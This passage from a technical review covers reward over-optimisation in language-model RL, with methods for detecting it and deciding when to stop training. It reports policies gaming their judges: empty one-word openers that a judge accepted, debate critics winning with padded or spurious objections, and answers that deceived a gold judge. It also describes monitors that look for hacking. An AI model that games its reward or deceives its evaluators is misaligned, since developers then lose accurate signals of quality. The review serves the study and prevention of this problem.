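(typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria).

Adding a criterion that belongs on the complete list lowers this limit. But the proposition doesn't guarantee that o3-mini will find such criteria, and it assumes no errors in verdicts or aggregation.

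Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for three passes through the data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics, on tests that include public benchmarks and held-out prompts whose rubrics contained no added criteria. This is evidence that the new criteria helped, but the 8% figure could reflect better peak performance, a slower decline after the peak, or both.

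The method takes a lot of compute. Each time a prompt appears in training, it requires eight extra answers, eight comparisons and a check for duplicates, and the judge has more criteria to mark. The rubric also keeps changing, so rewards from different steps can no longer be compared directly.

### Adding negative criteria

A less demanding way to cover faults the rubric misses is to write criteria against them before training. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier method called RIFL adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. Most of the added work is writing these criteria, and they can only cover failures that someone has anticipated.

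In a weighted sum, a policy can offset a fixed penalty by adding more material that earns credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reweighted rubrics to give −1 to criteria that called for needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. This was a weak trial of negative criteria, because only 2.6% of the criteria had a negative weight and the penalty was small.

ProRubric's failure clauses are stricter than a deduction, but removing most of them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the clauses help.

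The general criterion that asked answers to stay within scope and suit the user raised appropriateness by more than this. Before training, it also changed what the reward encouraged. Adding a needless test to an answer from the untrained model had made almost no difference to the reward, but with this criterion it lowered the reward by 4.6 points. The credit for merely naming an item fell from 7.3 points to 3.0.

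But such a broad criterion is hard to apply. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of untrained answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, it considered 52.0% of the failures unwarranted. Adding a criterion can therefore fill a gap in the rubric but also introduce new wrong verdicts. The gain in appropriateness was measured at the end of training, so it doesn't show how the added criterion affected the decline during training.

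### Training a verifier on known failures

Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had learned to write only openers such as "Solution", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them. To build a verifier that rejects such answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these examples and the 160,000 labelled answers that Su and colleagues had used for their verifier.

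The table gives acceptance rates for the ten empty answers on five datasets. The ten did not appear among the new training examples.

| Verifier | Average accepted | Highest for any answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with 20,000 known failures added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

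Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and adding known failures to the training data removed most of the remaining errors. The added examples did not make the verifier noticeably worse on normal answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

An even simpler change was to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference answer. On GSM8K, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to mark the answers.

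These acceptance rates were measured on fixed answers, so they don't show how Zhao and colleagues' verifier would affect the peak or the fall in training. Hardening a verifier reduces wrong verdicts only on failures like those it was trained on. Lyu and colleagues found that when they blocked one pattern, another could soon replace it. The fluent but wrong solutions that Wang's judges accepted are also much harder to collect as training examples than empty openers.

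### Debate as a training signal

Debate gives the judge help that can improve as the policy does. In the main version that Kenton and colleagues tested, the policy writes a solution and then, with a different prompt, argues as a critic that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both. If a share r of its votes accepts the solution, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic therefore gets more reward when it points out errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

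On the same competition mathematics as the baseline runs, peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with rewards for true correctness. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true-correctness rewards. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, and the judge kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Unlike Rubric Dropout, debate raised the peak as well as slowing the decline, and the gold score came from known answers.

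Training with debate was also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the apparent resistance to decline could therefore be because the solver had been optimised less by the same step, though the higher peak is harder to explain by slower training.

Debate slows training, requires a critique of each solution, and gives the judge more to read. It also gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, but it prevents the critic from fully explaining a complicated error. Weakening the judge further sped up exploitation, but Kenton and colleagues could offset this by letting the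 solver reply to the critique.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They think the results may differ because the policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, so that team limited how long the policy could reason.

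## When should training stop if no formula gives the peak?

The best-tested signal is the score a stronger judge gives the model's answers to held-out prompts. If that score has clearly fallen below its best while the training reward keeps rising, a developer can stop and return to the best saved checkpoint. Researchers have also proposed signals that need less compute, but have tested them on only a handful of runs, in simulation or with other kinds of reward.

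### Periodic grading by a stronger judge

Yang and colleagues trained to step 600 to study the decline, checking the gold score every 20 steps. The largest policy's score peaked by about step 240, so a developer who only wanted the best model could have skipped more than half of the run.

Suppose a gold grade costs 20 times as much as a training grade, roughly the price ratio in those runs, and each step scores 1,024 answers (an assumed batch size). Over 20 steps, the training judge grades 20,480 answers. Gold-grading 368 answers, the size of the science test, once in those 20 steps costs as much as 7,360 training grades and adds about 36% to the grading cost.

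The table gives the same calculation for other choices. Its last column is the standard error of the average score, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts.

| Held-out answers | Steps between checks | Added grading cost | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 300 | 50 | 12% | 1.4 |
| 368 | 20 | 36% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 39% | 0.8 |

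The percentages cover only the compute used for grading. Training also uses compute to generate the answers and update the policy, so total compute rises by a smaller percentage.

### Telling a fall from noise

With 300 prompts, the standard error is 25/√300, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval extends almost 3 points either side of the measured score. If a developer grades two checkpoints on different sets of 300 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a real fall of 2 points would often go unnoticed.

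Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes score differences less noisy, because a hard prompt lowers all the scores being compared. If the scores at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.7 across prompts, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.1 points.

Noise also makes the best checkpoint look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, or 2.2 points with 300 prompts. With 30 checkpoints, the excess is 2.9 points. Later scores will then tend to be lower, which looks like the start of over-optimisation even though quality hasn't changed. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts gives a fair estimate of its quality.

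### Stopping after repeated declines

A simple rule is to stop when the gold score has fallen at two checks in a row. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this rule for computing platforms that many customers share. Their system stops the run, keeps its best checkpoint and gives its processors to other jobs.

All the evidence for EvalStop comes from a simulator, which used formulas to generate score curves for 200 jobs, most of them reinforcement learning runs. About 60% of those runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. In the main test, the rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but the healthy jobs in that figure include other kinds of fine-tuning. Among improving reinforcement learning runs alone, the rate works out at about 2.3%.

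The rule did worse as they added noise to the scores. The final column applies the same correction.

| Standard deviation of the noise (points out of 100) | Declining runs stopped | Improving runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 4% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 11% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 69.6% | 22% |

Two simpler rules did badly. Stopping every run at a fixed point also stopped all the improving ones, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the declining runs. The platform saved 24.1% of the planned computing time when it checked after every 5% of a run, but only 0.7% when it checked after every 30%.

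These simulated runs had about six checks each and declined steeply, but real declines can be much more gradual. The medical gold score of Yang and colleagues' largest policy fell about 3 points over 18 checks. That is less than 0.2 points per check, far less than the likely noise. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If true quality is flat and the errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive declines somewhere in the run is 77% with 10 checks and over 99% with 30. Stopping a flat run does no harm, but a slowly improving run could trigger the rule almost as easily.

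When checks are frequent, it is therefore safer to compare the average of the last three scores with the best earlier average of three. This detects a slow decline because the losses accumulate, and it reduces the influence of a single lucky score. The two-decline rule can work when checks are further apart. In the weak-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and was lower at each of the next two checks, 50 steps apart. The rule would have stopped that run at step 300 of 450 and kept the peak checkpoint. This is only one run, though, and Zhang and colleagues themselves name replaying the rule on real training records as the main missing test.

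### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that requires no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. A policy meets many more criteria when it can see the rubric, and the gap measures how likely the policy is to write those better answers without seeing the rubric.

For each of 300 prompts, the current policy writes 10 answers with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates the probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric and once with only the prompt. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

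Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt, rubric)].

The gap is negative on average because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable with the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without being given the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy instead learns tricks that score well only with the training judge, the gap may stop closing or widen again.

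Mahmoud and colleagues measured the gap in their four main runs, and its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated.

Locating the peak is a harder test. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no warning in the weak-judge runs. But 100 steps is a wide margin, because in a 475-step run, a randomly chosen checkpoint would be that close to a mid-run peak about 40% of the time.

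Two medical runs with larger policies and the weak judge gave similar results. The gap and the panel score peaked at the same step for the 14-billion-parameter policy, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel score for the 32-billion-parameter one. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100. Choosing it by the training judge's score lost only 0.45 to 1.81 points, so a worse choice made little difference in these runs. We don't know whether the gap would give a timely warning of a collapse as steep as the one Yang and colleagues found in science.

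Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap's behaviour. The gap would also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse, but in the weak-judge medical run the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most under the weak judges, where the gap stopped closing.

A more serious limitation is that the gap can't detect faults the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. A developer relying on the gap alone would have kept training. There is also no obvious version for a generative verifier, which has no written criteria to put in the prompt.

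Measuring the gap takes a little compute. Each measurement requires 3,000 new answers, about as many as three training steps use with the batch size assumed above.

### Searching the training log

Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in CHERRL's judge, also built an agent to find where hacking starts in a training log. The agent is a language model with tools for reading answers and running calculations. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not the separate clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

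In the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from one run, where it gave step 383 instead of 301. Hacking emerged so gradually in that run that its start is hard to define. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had average errors of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the underlying model. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed hacking in three of the six runs. One of them also saw the scores, but this did not help.

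Each run had a single planted bias, which is easier to find than several subtle errors at once. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. An agent watching a live run would also have fewer late answers to compare with the early ones. It may be most useful after the gold score has started to fall, when it can tell a developer what the policy is exploiting. The start of hacking is not necessarily the best place to stop, since quality may peak at a different point.

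### Signals developed for other rewards

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, look for a divergence between training and held-out progress. They fit a curve to each score R, then express progress as

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀),

where R₀ is the starting score and R∞ is the fitted plateau. If the training score has gone from 0.3 to 0.75 on the way to 0.9, its progress is 0.75. If the held-out score has gone from 0.3 to 0.5 on the way to 0.7, its progress is only 0.5, so it is lagging.

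They also calculate a coupling ratio,

ρ = (rate at which the held-out score approaches its plateau) / (rate for the training score).

A ratio near 1 means the two scores are approaching their plateaus at the same rate, and a ratio near 0 suggests reward hacking. Ghosh and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of 4 and 16 answers. With groups of 4, the held-out score lagged in two of the models. The healthiest run was the smallest model with groups of 16.

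These runs computed the reward by checking the final answer against the known one, on both training and held-out problems. A lag in the held-out score therefore indicates overfitting more than exploitation of a judge. Detecting exploitation would require a gold judge to score the held-out problems.

The ratio has other problems as a stopping signal. The fitted curve only rises towards its plateau, so it can't represent a gold score that peaks and falls. The plateau is also hard to estimate before a run is nearly over. As the training score levels off, its rate of increase approaches zero and the ratio becomes meaningless. With rubrics, this could happen when a warning is needed, because the training reward may be close to its cap while quality declines.

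*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) suggests deciding when to stop by tracking the share of answers that are outliers inside the reward model. The team trains a preference reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps mainly what predicts people's preferences. They measure how far each new answer lies from the policy's answers before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread in every direction. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. The share of outliers indicates how severe the hacking is.

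Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers. But Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in standard reward models, and a prompted judge has not had the training these reward models get. A developer using rubrics would have to train one of them just to monitor the run. It is unknown whether that model would flag padded answers made of ordinary sentences.

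### Choosing n for best-of-n

Best-of-n is easier to calibrate because the policy stays fixed. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses one set of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1. At the peak of the best-of-n curve, a small change in n makes no difference. With Q(u), as before, for the average gold score at rank u, HedgeTune therefore solves

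∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and rounds the solution to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. For n = 10, the boundary is 0.905, so raising n further helps only if the top 10% or so of answers are good enough compared with those just below them. For the earlier invented rubric with three possible scores, the equation gives n = 4.4, and the best whole number is 4.

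HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the gold curve turns at most once, but the curve can turn more than once for rubrics with several possible scores. A safer approach is to use the same data to calculate the expected gold score for each candidate n and pick the n with the highest score. The number of scored answers limits how large an n one can assess. With 300 scored answers, only about five are in the top 1/64, so any estimate for n = 64 depends mainly on those five.

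Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on artificial errors and on small preference reward models, with another reward model supplying the gold scores. They also tuned a softer form of best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but is more likely to pick one with a high proxy score. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the softer form's expected gold score was about 10% higher than that of ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They did not test rubric judges or generative verifiers. Like the theorem, the calculation does not apply to GRPO.

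### A procedure for a training run

The following steps combine these signals. Some have direct evidence behind them, while others are a matter of judgement.

1. Audit the judge before training. Compare its verdicts on several hundred of the policy's own answers with those of a stronger panel, and measure its exposure to known empty or evasive answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges and Lyu and colleagues' tests of exposure provide good evidence for this step. An audit can't show that a judge is safe, because training may uncover errors that it missed.

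2. Choose the held-out prompts, the gold criteria and the stopping rule before looking at any results. The criteria should cover qualities that the training rubric leaves out. The evidence for this is strong, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* coverage rose while appropriateness collapsed, and a rule based on coverage would have let the run continue. Writing the rule down in advance is a judgement, borrowed from experimental practice. It makes it harder to explain away a decline after spending a lot on a run.

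3. Save a checkpoint at every gold check, and include the untrained model as the first. Any rule that waits for a decline will stop after the peak, so the developer needs a way back. The early checks should be close together, because most of the damage in that experiment came within the first 50 steps. Checking every 10 steps at first and every 20 to 50 later is a reasonable choice, but no experiment has compared schedules.

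4. Stop when the training reward is still rising and the gold score has stayed below its best by more than the noise for at least two checks. This divergence has appeared in real runs with both rubric judges and language-model verifiers, so there is good evidence for watching it. The exact threshold and number of checks are judgements. The self-internalization gap can serve as a prompt for extra gold grading, but six runs are too few to let it stop training by itself.

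5. Have people review the result before using it. They should compare answers from the chosen checkpoint, the untrained model and the last checkpoint, without knowing which is which. The case for human review is strong, because it was reading the answers that exposed the deception of the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The number of answers to review is a judgement. With 100 comparisons between two models, the 95% interval is about 10 percentage points either side, so a preference of 55% to 45% would not settle which is better. If the reviewers prefer the untrained model, an earlier checkpoint may still be worth testing, but the reward itself probably needs to change before another run.
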